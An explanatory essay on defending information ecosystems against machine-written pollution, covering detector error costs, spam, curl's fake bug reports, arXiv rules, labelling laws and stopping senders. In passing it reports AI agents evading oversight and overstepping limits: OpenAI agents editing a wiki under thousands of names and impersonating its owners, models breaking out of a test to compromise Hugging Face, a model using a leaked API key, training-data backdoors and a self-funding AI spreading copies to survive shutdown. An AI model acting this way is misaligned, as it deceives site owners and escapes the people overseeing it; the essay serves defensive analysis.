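People can get around internet censorship with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides the sites they visit, but many don't try. In an experiment published in 2019, the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet. Nearly half never used it, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked foreign news sites. When the researchers temporarily encouraged students to read these sites, many kept reading them afterward and changed their political views. They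 passed on a little of what they learned to their roommates.

This is good evidence that a leaky fence can still have a large effect. It also counts against the worry that whatever gets in will spread without limit. However, the leaked material was news that few students had been looking for and some may have been wary of discussing, whereas a polluter would choose stories that people enjoy repeating.

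Demand can also change suddenly. The political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found that when China blocked Instagram in September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, many users turned to VPNs to regain access. Some then joined Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked for years.

The Great Firewall keeps out what the Chinese government dislikes, whether or not it is true, so it doesn't test whether a border makes information more reliable. Conditions inside suggest that a border need not, because it doesn't protect against pollution by the people who control it. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Roberts estimated in 2017 that the government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year, mostly to distract people from sensitive subjects.

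### Proving origin and excluding everything else

The health agency whose notices someone is forging can sign every notice, and readers' software can reject any notice in its name that lacks a valid signature. The agency then doesn't need a detector. However many forgeries appear, readers whose software checks signatures will fully trust the agency's real notices again. This works because the agency wants people to recognise it and will do what signing requires. It doesn't need the forger's cooperation, because the forger cannot produce a valid signature without the agency's secret key.

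Keeping pollution out in general is much harder, because someone has to judge all the unsigned material. Most of it comes from honest people who don't know about C2PA. A polluter can study the filter, rewrite a text until it passes, and try again under another name. Better detectors make this harder, but polluters will still try to defeat them.

A site could avoid these judgements by admitting only signed material, but it would lose anonymous witnesses, old forum threads and small publishers without the right software. It would still admit signed articles whose authors had believed a planted page, and an AI actor with its own money could pay somebody to sign its material.

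## What would filtering at the boundary cost?

Any fence that admits text from outside needs a filter, and every filter lets in some unwanted text and keeps out some wanted text. Both kinds of error cause harm, and reducing one usually increases the other.

### A million pages

Suppose someone wants to build a clean collection from a million web pages, of which 24% are machine-written, roughly the share that Visokay and colleagues estimate. There are then 240,000 machine-written pages and 760,000 human ones. A filter that catches 95% of the machine-written pages and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones discards 7,600 human pages and leaves 12,000 machine-written ones, or 1.6% of what remains.

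If polluters disguise their text and the filter's sensitivity falls to 50%, 120,000 machine-written pages get through. The filter's owner can try to restore sensitivity to 95% by flagging pages on weaker evidence. If that raises the false positive rate to 20%, the collection loses 152,000 human-written pages.

| Filter | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Human pages lost | Machine-written pages left | Machine-written share of what remains |
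|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed, no evasion | 95% | 1% | 7,600 | 12,000 | 1.6% |
| Assumed, with evasion | 50% | 1% | 7,600 | 120,000 | 13.8% |
| Assumed, stricter | 95% | 20% | 152,000 | 12,000 | 1.9% |
| Open Pangram, English | 72% | 4.5% | 34,200 | 67,200 | 8.5% |
| Commercial Pangram, English | 87% | 0.01% | about 80 | 31,200 | 3.9% |

The 24% is an estimate from real pages, but the error rates in the first three rows are assumptions. The last two rows use rates that Visokay and colleagues measured or that follow from their results. Those rates come from test collections and old web pages, so they are only a rough guide to how either program would perform on today's web.

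A 20% false positive rate is plausible, since the open version of Pangram exceeded it on pages that mixed English with another language. Its false positives also clustered within websites, probably because it was reacting to the sites' templates. A filter like this could remove every page of one small archive and leave other archives intact.

The effect of 12,000 leftover pages depends on what is in them. If they were ordinary product pages, they would barely dilute the collection. But in the experiments described earlier, 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor, and 12,000 is 48 times that number. The leftovers are also likely to include a disproportionate number of pages by polluters who took care to get past the filter.

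Filtering pages by origin is also a poor way to remove false ones. Suppose 10% of machine-written pages and 5% of human-written pages contain a serious falsehood (both figures are invented). The first filter in the table would discard about 23,000 false pages and 212,000 accurate ones, nearly all of them machine-written. The share of false pages would fall only from 6.2% to 5.1%, because almost all the false human-written pages would get through.

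### The price of spam

Email has had filters for decades, so it gives an idea of what a long contest with polluters costs. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year. Spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide.

Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 100, which Rao and Reiley call the externality ratio. An externality is a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision. For every dollar that spammers and their merchants took in, other people lost about $100. The ratio compares American costs with worldwide revenue, so it would presumably be higher if it included everyone's costs. In a working-paper version, Reiley and Rao calculated that the ratio was at least 100 times that of car pollution and three times that of car theft.

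The ratio also shows why spammers didn't stop. By Hardin's logic, if spam does 100 times as much damage as it earns, only a spammer who bears more than 1% of the damage has a reason to stop, and spammers bear far less than that.

Spammers sent about 100 billion messages a day, according to *The Economics of Spam* (2012), a Conversable Economist summary by the editor of the journal that published the study. At that volume, $200 million a year comes to about $5.50 per million messages. Email providers filtered out the vast majority of spam before anyone saw it.

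Much of the $20 billion was therefore the cost of defence. *The economics of spam* (Hern, 2012) lists filtering services, more than five times the server capacity that email would otherwise need, and the time people spend on spam that gets through. People also miss real messages that filters put in the junk folder. In *The surprising economics of spam* (Wood, 2012), Rao says such mistakes were one of the two main ways spam wasted people's time.

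The filters were still worth having. Rao and Reiley say the cost would have been much higher without them. But large providers can filter more cheaply than small ones, which helped concentrate email among a few companies. Filters for machine-written text may have the same effect, because a small forum can't afford to build its own detector and has to rely on somebody else's.

### curl and the bug reports

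Spam is usually easy to dismiss once somebody looks at it, but a plausible false report of a security flaw can take hours. Such reports have taken up the time of the maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices.

In April 2019, curl began paying people who found security flaws. It paid a little over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, according to its founder, Daniel Stenberg, who wrote the blog post *The pressure* (2026). More than 15% of reports used to describe a real flaw, but in 2025 the share fell below 5% as people sent in reports that language models had made up.

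Stenberg wrote in an earlier post on daniel.haxx.se that each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report. The team therefore worked 10 to 80 hours for each real flaw when 15% of reports were real, and 30 to 240 hours when 5% were.

According to LWN, Stenberg tried milder measures first. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. People he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped, but not enough. On 31 January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports and moved reporting to a different website.

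The number of reports dropped sharply, though the change of website may have contributed. In March, curl went back to its old reporting site, HackerOne, still without paying for reports. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that made-up reports were no longer a problem, although almost every report now involved AI. Ending the payments removed one motive for inventing flaws, but it can't explain why the remaining reports got so much better, which is more likely due to better AI models.

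Accurate machine-written reports also take work to handle. By May, curl was receiving more than one good report a day, twice the rate of 2025, and the team was close to exhaustion. Since 26 October, people have had to report minor flaws in public so that outsiders can help with the work, as Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* and related posts. He accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws before users get a fix.

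Banning AI-assisted reports would have spared the team this work, but it would also have kept out very useful ones. In September, a researcher at Anthropic used the company's new scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in a long time. A malicious server could have used it to run code on a user's computer, though Stenberg thought a successful attack unlikely. Even before the payments ended, he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

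### arXiv's restrictions

Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers on arXiv before other experts have reviewed them. Volunteer moderators do only basic checks. Over the past year, arXiv has introduced or tightened four restrictions:

| Date | Restriction |
|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | Computer scientists must get review articles and position papers through peer review before posting them |
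| 21 January 2026 | First-time authors need an endorsement from an established author in their field |
| July 2026 | Authors who leave unchecked AI output in a paper, such as invented references, risk a one-year suspension |
| 1 October 2026 | Nobody may submit more than two papers a month |

The first of these, which arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025), uses a paper's type as a sign of whether a language model wrote it. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested how well that works. They estimated that language models had written 21.4% of recent review and position papers in computer science and 14.0% of other papers. But the other papers were so much more numerous that they included almost six times as many machine-written ones.

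The restriction on reviews and position papers catches only about one in seven AI-written papers, and nearly four-fifths of the papers it holds back are human-written. Authors can still post these papers after peer review, so the restriction mostly delays them. The delay affects some fields much more than others, because reviews and position papers make up about half of the papers on computers and society but only about 3% of those on computer vision.

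The suspensions require much stronger evidence. A reference to a paper that doesn't exist is hard to explain innocently, so this filter should catch few careful authors. But anyone who checks the references can avoid it. arXiv's scientific director told CERN Courier (2026) that screening tools have a "short useful lifetime" because AI models change and authors adapt.

arXiv introduced the monthly limit after receiving 40,363 papers in September 2026, twice as many as two years earlier. Those papers led to almost 9,000 requests for staff and moderators to handle, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

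The two-paper limit has had no visible effect on volume so far. Contaldi (2026) found that by 23 October, arXiv had already received 14% more papers than in the whole of October 2025. Such a limit works only if a few people are each sending many papers. In mathematics, where submissions doubled in a year, about two-thirds of the growth came from an increase in the number of authors. Fewer than a quarter of September's mathematics papers had an author with three or more papers that month.

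Contaldi counted papers without judging their quality, so the surge may include a lot of good mathematics. A filter that rejected papers based on their origin would discard his own study. An AI agent retrieved the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft in under four hours, which he thinks would normally have taken at least a week. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the limit, objects that how much science enters the record each month now depends on how much time volunteer moderators have.

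SocArXiv, a similar service for social science, filtered by subject instead. According to its director, Cohen (2026), it turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, regardless of who wrote them, to relieve its moderators and gain time to write a policy.

### Mass removals

Large platforms can remove material on a scale that volunteers cannot. A New York Times report, summarised in Chinese by the news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) in *先生成后治理* (2026), gives figures for three of them. Spotify removed 75 million tracks in 2025, including bulk uploads and duplicates. YouTube removed 130,000 low-quality channels within six months. TikTok deleted more than 377,000 videos in the first quarter of 2026 for breaking its AI rules, but it has labelled more than 3 billion as AI-generated and left them up.

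Google's researchers looked for YouTube accounts that uploaded unusually fast or reused the same templates, rather than judging videos one at a time. They found 50,000 clusters of such accounts. This method should work better against a mass producer than against one careful account, and it doesn't depend on recognising AI text. Some experts worry that it also catches honest people who publish a lot.

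The companies' totals don't show how many removals were mistakes. If 1% of Spotify's removals were wrong, musicians lost 750,000 tracks, but at an error rate of 0.01% they lost 7,500. The totals also don't show that the removed tracks had harmed listeners. On the streaming service Deezer, nearly half of the tracks added each day are AI-generated, but many of those have never been played.

### People wrongly flagged

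In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled more than half of the essays by non-native speakers as machine-written, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Many early detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of machine writing, and people writing in a second language tend to use more common words and simpler sentences.

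Newer detectors make far fewer mistakes overall. The commercial version of Pangram made almost none on old web pages, and Elazar and Antoniak found none when they ran Pangram on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022. This is encouraging because non-native English speakers write many such papers, but neither test directly compared native with non-native writers. The old bias may have almost disappeared, or it may persist at a low level.

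Detection can be biased against particular types of paper, too. Elazar and Antoniak also used a method that uses the adjectives in a group of papers to estimate how much of the text is machine-written. Before they corrected it, the method classed 13.1% of review papers from before ChatGPT as machine-written, but only 1.9% of other papers. Anyone relying on the uncorrected method would have wrongly suspected review papers about seven times as often as other papers.

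Even a detector with a very low error rate can seriously harm the few people it wrongly flags. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and Visokay and colleagues, who describe the case, say the question remains unsettled. Drafts and notes may help a writer's defence, but a language model can produce those too.

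In the summer of 2026, the newsletter platform Substack introduced a detector built on Pangram. According to the New York Times report, some writers complained that it flagged posts they had written themselves and left them to prove their authorship without being able to inspect the score. If a platform checks 10 million human-written posts, a detector with a 1% false positive rate wrongly flags 100,000 of them, and one with a 0.01% rate still wrongly flags 1,000.

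### Privacy and lost corrections

A community that checks people instead of texts avoids these accusations but creates other problems. Before January 2026, a university email address was enough to submit a first paper to arXiv. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that the new endorsement rule is meant to stop fraudulent submissions. The rule also makes entry harder for honest newcomers who don't know anyone established in the field.

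Requiring proof of legal identity would exclude different people. A nurse who wants to report falsified patient records may stay silent if the site, or whoever checks her documents, can connect the post to her name. Even a credential that hides her name may not reassure her. A strict identity rule can therefore deter witnesses like her more than polluters who have the money to pay somebody else to pass the check.

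A community that blocks outside information also blocks corrections of its own mistakes. A hospital that accepted only text from before 2022 would have no information about any drug approved since. A less severe problem is delay. arXiv now posts a review article only after a journal or conference has accepted it, so a review that exposes an error takes longer to appear there.

*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models how screening can block correction. Suppose an AI system gives a wrong answer to a scientific question. A share *s* of papers simply repeat it, and the authors of the rest investigate carefully and get the right answer with probability *q*. Reviewers accept every paper that agrees with the AI but only a share *r* of those that disagree. A summary that goes with the majority of accepted papers will be right only if

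*s* < 1 − 1 / (*q*(1 + *r*))

If careful papers are right 90% of the time and reviewers accept all dissent, the summary stays right until about 44% of papers merely repeat the AI. If reviewers accept half of the dissenting papers, that limit falls to 26%, and if they accept one in five, it falls to 7%. If they accept fewer than one in nine, the summary is wrong even if every author investigates carefully.

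The paper concludes that AI summaries should draw on an unfiltered server, and that arXiv's peer-review requirement works against this. The formula shows how a filter that favours agreement can preserve an error. But the recommendation depends on who submits, and the model doesn't include anyone who floods the server with false dissent. A polluter who could do so with little effort would win the majority vote. A filter that rejected invented data, whichever side it supported, would avoid both problems but require much more work.

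### Choosing what to lose

The choice of filter can be written as a sum of two costs:

total cost = *M* × (1 − sensitivity) × *a* + *H* × false positive rate × *b*

*M* and *H* are the numbers of machine-written and human pages, *a* is the average harm from letting in a machine-written page, and *b* is the average loss from discarding a human one. The cost of running the filter is extra. If most machine-written pages are useful, *a* is negative and the filter does harm even when it makes no mistakes.

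In the million-page example, once evasion has weakened the filter, its operator can keep it or switch to the stricter one. The stricter filter stops another 108,000 machine-written pages but also loses another 144,400 human-written ones. Switching is worthwhile only if letting in a machine-written page does at least 1.3 times as much harm as losing a human-written one.

Losing an ordinary human page does very little harm to a training corpus, because the web has many more like it. Letting in an ordinary machine-written page usually does little harm too, as long as the developer also keeps plenty of human text. Either mistake can do more harm when the subject is rare. If only three pages describe a disease, the stricter filter has a 0.8% chance of discarding all three when its errors are independent, but a 20% chance when the pages are on one website and the filter judges the whole site at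 once. A developer could relax the filter for rare subjects, but a polluter also needs the fewest pages to distort those subjects.

A newsroom handles far fewer items and can have a person check them, so it doesn't need to discard everything that looks machine-written. Publishing a false story can damage its reputation for years, but an ignored tip may be one nobody else has. It makes sense for editors to accept tips freely, use a filter to decide which to check first, and be strict about what they print. This mainly takes staff time. If only one tip in 20 is real, as with curl's reports in 2025, they have to check about 20 for each real one. Stenberg asks people who report a flaw to include a short program that triggers it, and editors can give priority to tips that come with documents or names to call, whether or not a chatbot wrote the message.

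Someone looking up a medicine loses little if a search engine hides one of 50 accurate pages, but may be badly hurt by a false one, so a strict filter makes sense. The same person would want a lenient filter for email, because missing a letter from the hospital is worse than having to delete ten advertisements. A company usually sets these filters, and users rarely see what they remove. Pinterest now lets people limit how many AI-generated posts they see, and TikTok is testing a similar control. These settings let readers choose how strict the filter is, but they don't help a writer whose work the platform has wrongly labelled as AI-generated.

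## Can the sender be stopped instead?

Shutting down a sender prevents everything it would have sent later, whereas a filter has to judge every item that arrives. Christiano's essay on the strategy-stealing assumption ends with a similar thought, that a large majority doesn't have to copy a small party's harmful plan because its members can band together and stop that party. People with 99% of the world's resources wouldn't need to answer a polluter's fake reviews if they could shut the polluter down.

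To stop a sender, people have to notice the pollution, trace it to the sender, and have power over that sender or over the companies that supply its computers and accounts. On DseWiki, the last step was the fastest. The editing nearly stopped within about a day of OpenAI's first visits, but those visits came four weeks after the agents' first post. At close to 600 posts a day, each week of delay added about 4,000 posts.

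How much harm a delay does depends on what the polluter is trying to do. Agents posting at the DseWiki rate would need ten hours to write the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in Souly's experiments. But if their posts reached a developer's training data as rarely as Graf and colleagues estimate for comments on randomly chosen pages, they would need more than ten months to get 250 documents into the data. A defender who takes a month to find the sender could therefore be far too late or have months to spare. Shutting down the sender also leaves its old posts in place, where search engines and web archives can still copy them.

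### What the labelling laws require

Labels could make machine-written pollution easier to notice. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires them, began to apply on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that lawmakers passed in July, gave developers of systems already on the market until 2 December to meet one of the duties, adding technical marks to their output, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The table follows the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026).

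| Who | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Providers, which develop AI systems | Design the system to tell people they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers | Put machine-readable marks on what the system generates | 2 August 2026 (2 December for older systems) |
| Deployers, which use AI systems in their work | Label deepfakes, and AI-generated text on matters of public interest that had no human review or editorial control | 2 August 2026 |

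A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, the Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported in August. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* says the rules also cover providers outside the EU if anyone uses their systems' output there.

The duty to label text has a large gap. A propagandist who pays someone to review each article before publication can argue that the articles need no label. Invented product reviews may not need one either, if they don't count as a matter of public interest.

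Machine-readable marks are harder to avoid for anyone who uses a commercial chatbot, but they do little to identify the sender. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic will watermark text from future Claude models to comply with the Act. The watermark helps show whether Claude was involved in writing a text, but nobody can trace it to a person or a conversation. Short texts are also a problem. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice on marking, says watermarking harms quality only in very short texts and puts the threshold at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Many reviews and forum posts are shorter than that.

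The law applies to agents as well as chatbots. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, explains that under the Commission's draft guidelines an agent must identify itself to anyone it interacts with, not only to the person who gave it the task. This seems to cover an agent that writes to a wiki's moderator. But the Act excludes research and development (European Commission, 2026), and OpenAI's agents were doing timed research tasks. This exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so lawyers could argue either way about a training exercise that reached live websites. Another exclusion, for people who deploy AI in a purely personal capacity, may cover the anonymous hobbyist behind MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a software maintainer.

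China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since 1 September 2025, require developers to add hidden labels to a file's metadata and, in many cases, visible ones too. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and tell readers what they find. If a platform finds no label but detects other traces of AI, it must mark the item as suspected AI content. A user can ask a developer for output without the visible label, but the developer must then record who asked and keep that record for at least six months.

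That record could help an investigator trace a polluter, which a watermark without a name cannot do, but it could equally help the authorities find a critic. Like a C2PA record, the hidden label also disappears when someone copies and pastes the text.

### Knowing whose agent it is

A moderator who sees an agent misbehaving needs to know whom to contact. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined what the developers of 30 widely used agents had made public by the end of 2025. The project had contributors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and other universities.

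| What the developers' public information shows | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI | 21 |
| A stable name and network addresses that websites can check | 7 |
| A name and address that make the agent look like a person using a browser | 6 |
| A cryptographic signature on every request | 1 |
| A statement that its web crawlers obey robots.txt, the file in which a site lists what bots may visit | 6 |
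| A way for the user to pause or stop the agent | 20 |

A program that requests a web page normally sends a line of text with its name, but it can send any name. A site can use the published network addresses to check whether the name is genuine. A signature is better evidence, but ChatGPT Agent was the only agent that signed its requests. If the agents on DseWiki had signed theirs, the moderator could have identified OpenAI in June.

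The index relies on public documents, so some of the 21 agents may disclose more than those documents show. Only four developers sent substantive corrections. The figures also predate the EU's disclosure duty, so current practice may be better. More importantly for pollution, Staufer and colleagues left out companies' internal agents, which caused most of the documented incidents.

Developers have a reason not to identify their agents, because sites can easily block identified agents. The search company Perplexity argues that its assistant works "just like a human assistant" and so need not follow the rules that sites write for bots. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. A developer that identifies its agents voluntarily may lose customers to one whose agents can get into more sites, which is the same problem Hardin described.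 A law that binds every developer would remove this disadvantage, at least among companies that obey it.

### Who has to report an incident

Tracing would be much quicker if developers reported what their agents had done. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the public learned of it the next day. OpenAI handled that as a security incident, but it treated the wiki posts as a research finding about misalignment, according to SiliconANGLE, and disclosed nothing until outsiders published them.

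When OpenAI admitted this in September, it acknowledged that AI companies had no agreed rules for disclosing misalignment, according to CTech's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard*. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI published the framework it had promised. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out which examples the company will report and what each report will include.

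The six cases that OpenAI published with the framework all involved unreleased models or training runs, according to *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026). Publishing them is useful because outsiders have almost no other way to learn about such cases. But the framework is voluntary and covers one company, which decides what counts as reportable. A company under commercial pressure could stop publishing reports or publish only the mild ones.

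European officials have complained about relying on companies' goodwill. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, objected that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post, Yicai reports. Since August, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, examine the models, impose fines and have a model withdrawn from the market. National authorities have been slower to prepare. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission about the contact point the Act requires.

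A report to a regulator may still do little for the person cleaning up. Four days after confirming its role, OpenAI had not contacted DseWiki's host. A duty to notify owners of affected sites would give them the agents' usernames and dates of activity, so that nobody has to find the posts by guessing which odd phrases to search for.

### What hosts and platforms can do

Hosting companies can cut off a sender without its cooperation. Nearly all the edits on DseWiki came from Microsoft's cloud service, so Microsoft could presumably have identified the customer responsible. But the moderator would have had to know this, reach the right department and persuade it that a customer was misusing the service.

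Model developers can also withdraw access to their models. Nearly all the agents in the index use OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, so these three companies could disable most of the agents, including those that other firms sell. They cannot do this to an agent that runs on a downloaded model.

Platforms control where a polluter's text appears, and YouTube and Spotify already remove huge amounts of material. The EU's labelling article does not add to their duties. The law firm Covington explains that under the Commission's guidelines, a platform that only passes on other people's AI content is not a deployer, because it has no authority over the system that made the content. The guidelines encourage platforms to keep any marks already on the content. If a platform strips them, the provider's marking may be useless to readers.

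### A company, a state and an AI with its own money

These measures work best against a developer's own agents. A company such as OpenAI has an address, customers in Europe and the ability to shut its agents down. It also wants to avoid fines and damage to its reputation. If another of its agents started filling a wiki with posts, noticing the problem would again be harder than stopping it. The company can make such activity easier to notice by signing its agents' requests and monitoring its own records.

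A rival state's AI is much harder to stop. The Commission can say that its rules cover foreign providers, but it can't easily collect a fine from a propaganda group with no business in the EU. A state can also host its own websites and run its own models, so no foreign company can switch them off. The Pravda network's roughly 150 sites were easy enough to identify, but that didn't shut them down. European governments can order companies under their jurisdiction to block a site, and chatbot makers can remove it from their search results, but these measures have the same errors and drawbacks as other filtering.

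States do sometimes use other countries' AI services. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on accounts it closed for taking part in covert influence campaigns. Closing an account forces the operators to open another one or switch to a model they control, which makes their work harder but doesn't stop them.

An AI that pays for its own hosting would have no operator to fine or persuade. None of the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Wikimedia reported in 2026 involved such a system, and neither did the MJ Rathbun case. OpenAI's agents ran on computers that somebody else paid for. It may still have happened elsewhere, since a hosting company might see nothing unusual in a customer who pays on time and never calls.

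Some of the necessary steps have happened, however. Constantin describes an internal OpenAI model that tried to sign up for disposable email accounts and searched public code for leaked API keys, which are passwords that give a program access to a paid service. The model found one and used it. It was looking for earnings figures, but a system trying to keep itself running could use the same methods.

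Hosts and payment companies could still cut off a self-funding AI once they had identified it, but it could keep copies in several places. If it had copies with ten hosts, and each host had an independent 90% chance of removing its copy, at least one copy would survive about 65% of the time and could make more. The hosts would have to share information and act together to do much better.

### Would well-behaved AI do the stopping?

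People might leave this work to AI systems that serve them. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that this would fail in many scenarios, even with very powerful systems. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities.) Attack may be easier than defence, the defending systems may lack resources, and people may not trust them enough to let them act. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would make up for these disadvantages.

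The remaining options are drastic. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, or build a friendly AGI that defends them without accepting human correction. They might also set up a huge defence system after a catastrophe. Byrnes considers all of these unlikely, partly because responsible people would be reluctant to use AI so aggressively.

The point about trust applies to information. A well-behaved bot that removed false claims from Wikipedia would have to wait for editors' approval, whereas OpenAI's agents edited without asking. Wikipedia could give the defending bot more freedom, but then a mistaken or manipulated bot could delete accurate articles just as quickly.

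One answer to Byrnes is Christiano's majority argument that if people and their AI systems hold nearly all the world's resources, they can overwhelm a small opponent even with an inefficient defence. But resources don't help if nobody knows the opponent exists, and a polluter can stay hidden longer than an attacker who damages something its owner checks every day.

Whether the sender can be stopped also depends on when a misaligned AI would act. An AI that expects its developer to replace it within months may prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat, according to *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*. It may also overestimate its abilities or have a much less ambitious goal than taking over the world. In any of these cases, the first out-of-control systems could appear while they are still weaker than humanity. OpenAI's wiki agents are a fairly good example, since they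 pursued good scores and often used names that pointed to their maker. But careless agents are the easiest to find, so their behavior is weak evidence of how a careful one would act.

Byrnes's argument is also stronger for catastrophes than for most pollution. A defence that stops nine attacks with engineered viruses and misses the tenth has failed, but partial success still helps a lot against diluted evidence. If half of all reports are planted, a report multiplies the odds by 1.7, and shutting down the senders of 90% of the planted ones raises that factor to 5. Partial success is less reassuring for a backdoor or an obscure medical question, where one remaining polluter may be enough to do the harm.

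### The same powers against honest speakers

Anyone with the power to silence polluters can also silence people telling the truth. The risk is greatest when officials judge content. A minister who wants to suppress an accurate report on hospital deaths can call it misleading because it left out some context.

A polluter can also abuse the power to remove senders by getting its critics removed. Sadasivan and colleagues forged a model's watermark. If a platform closed accounts whenever it detected that watermark, an attacker could post forged text in a critic's name. The wiki agents impersonated the site's owners, and an agent that did the same in a complaint to a hosting company might get an honest site taken down. Hosts can reduce this danger by checking who is complaining and letting the accused reply, but both steps give a real polluter more time.

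Rules about behaviour are safer than rules about truth. A wiki could have blocked OpenAI's agents for using 3,700 names and running unapproved bots, without having to decide whether any post about cancer in Iowa was accurate. A duty to identify agents is similarly narrow, as long as it doesn't become a duty for everyone to prove they're human. But rules about behaviour can still catch the wrong people. If a hundred witnesses post the same true account of police violence within an hour, many from new accounts, they can look a lot like a swarm.
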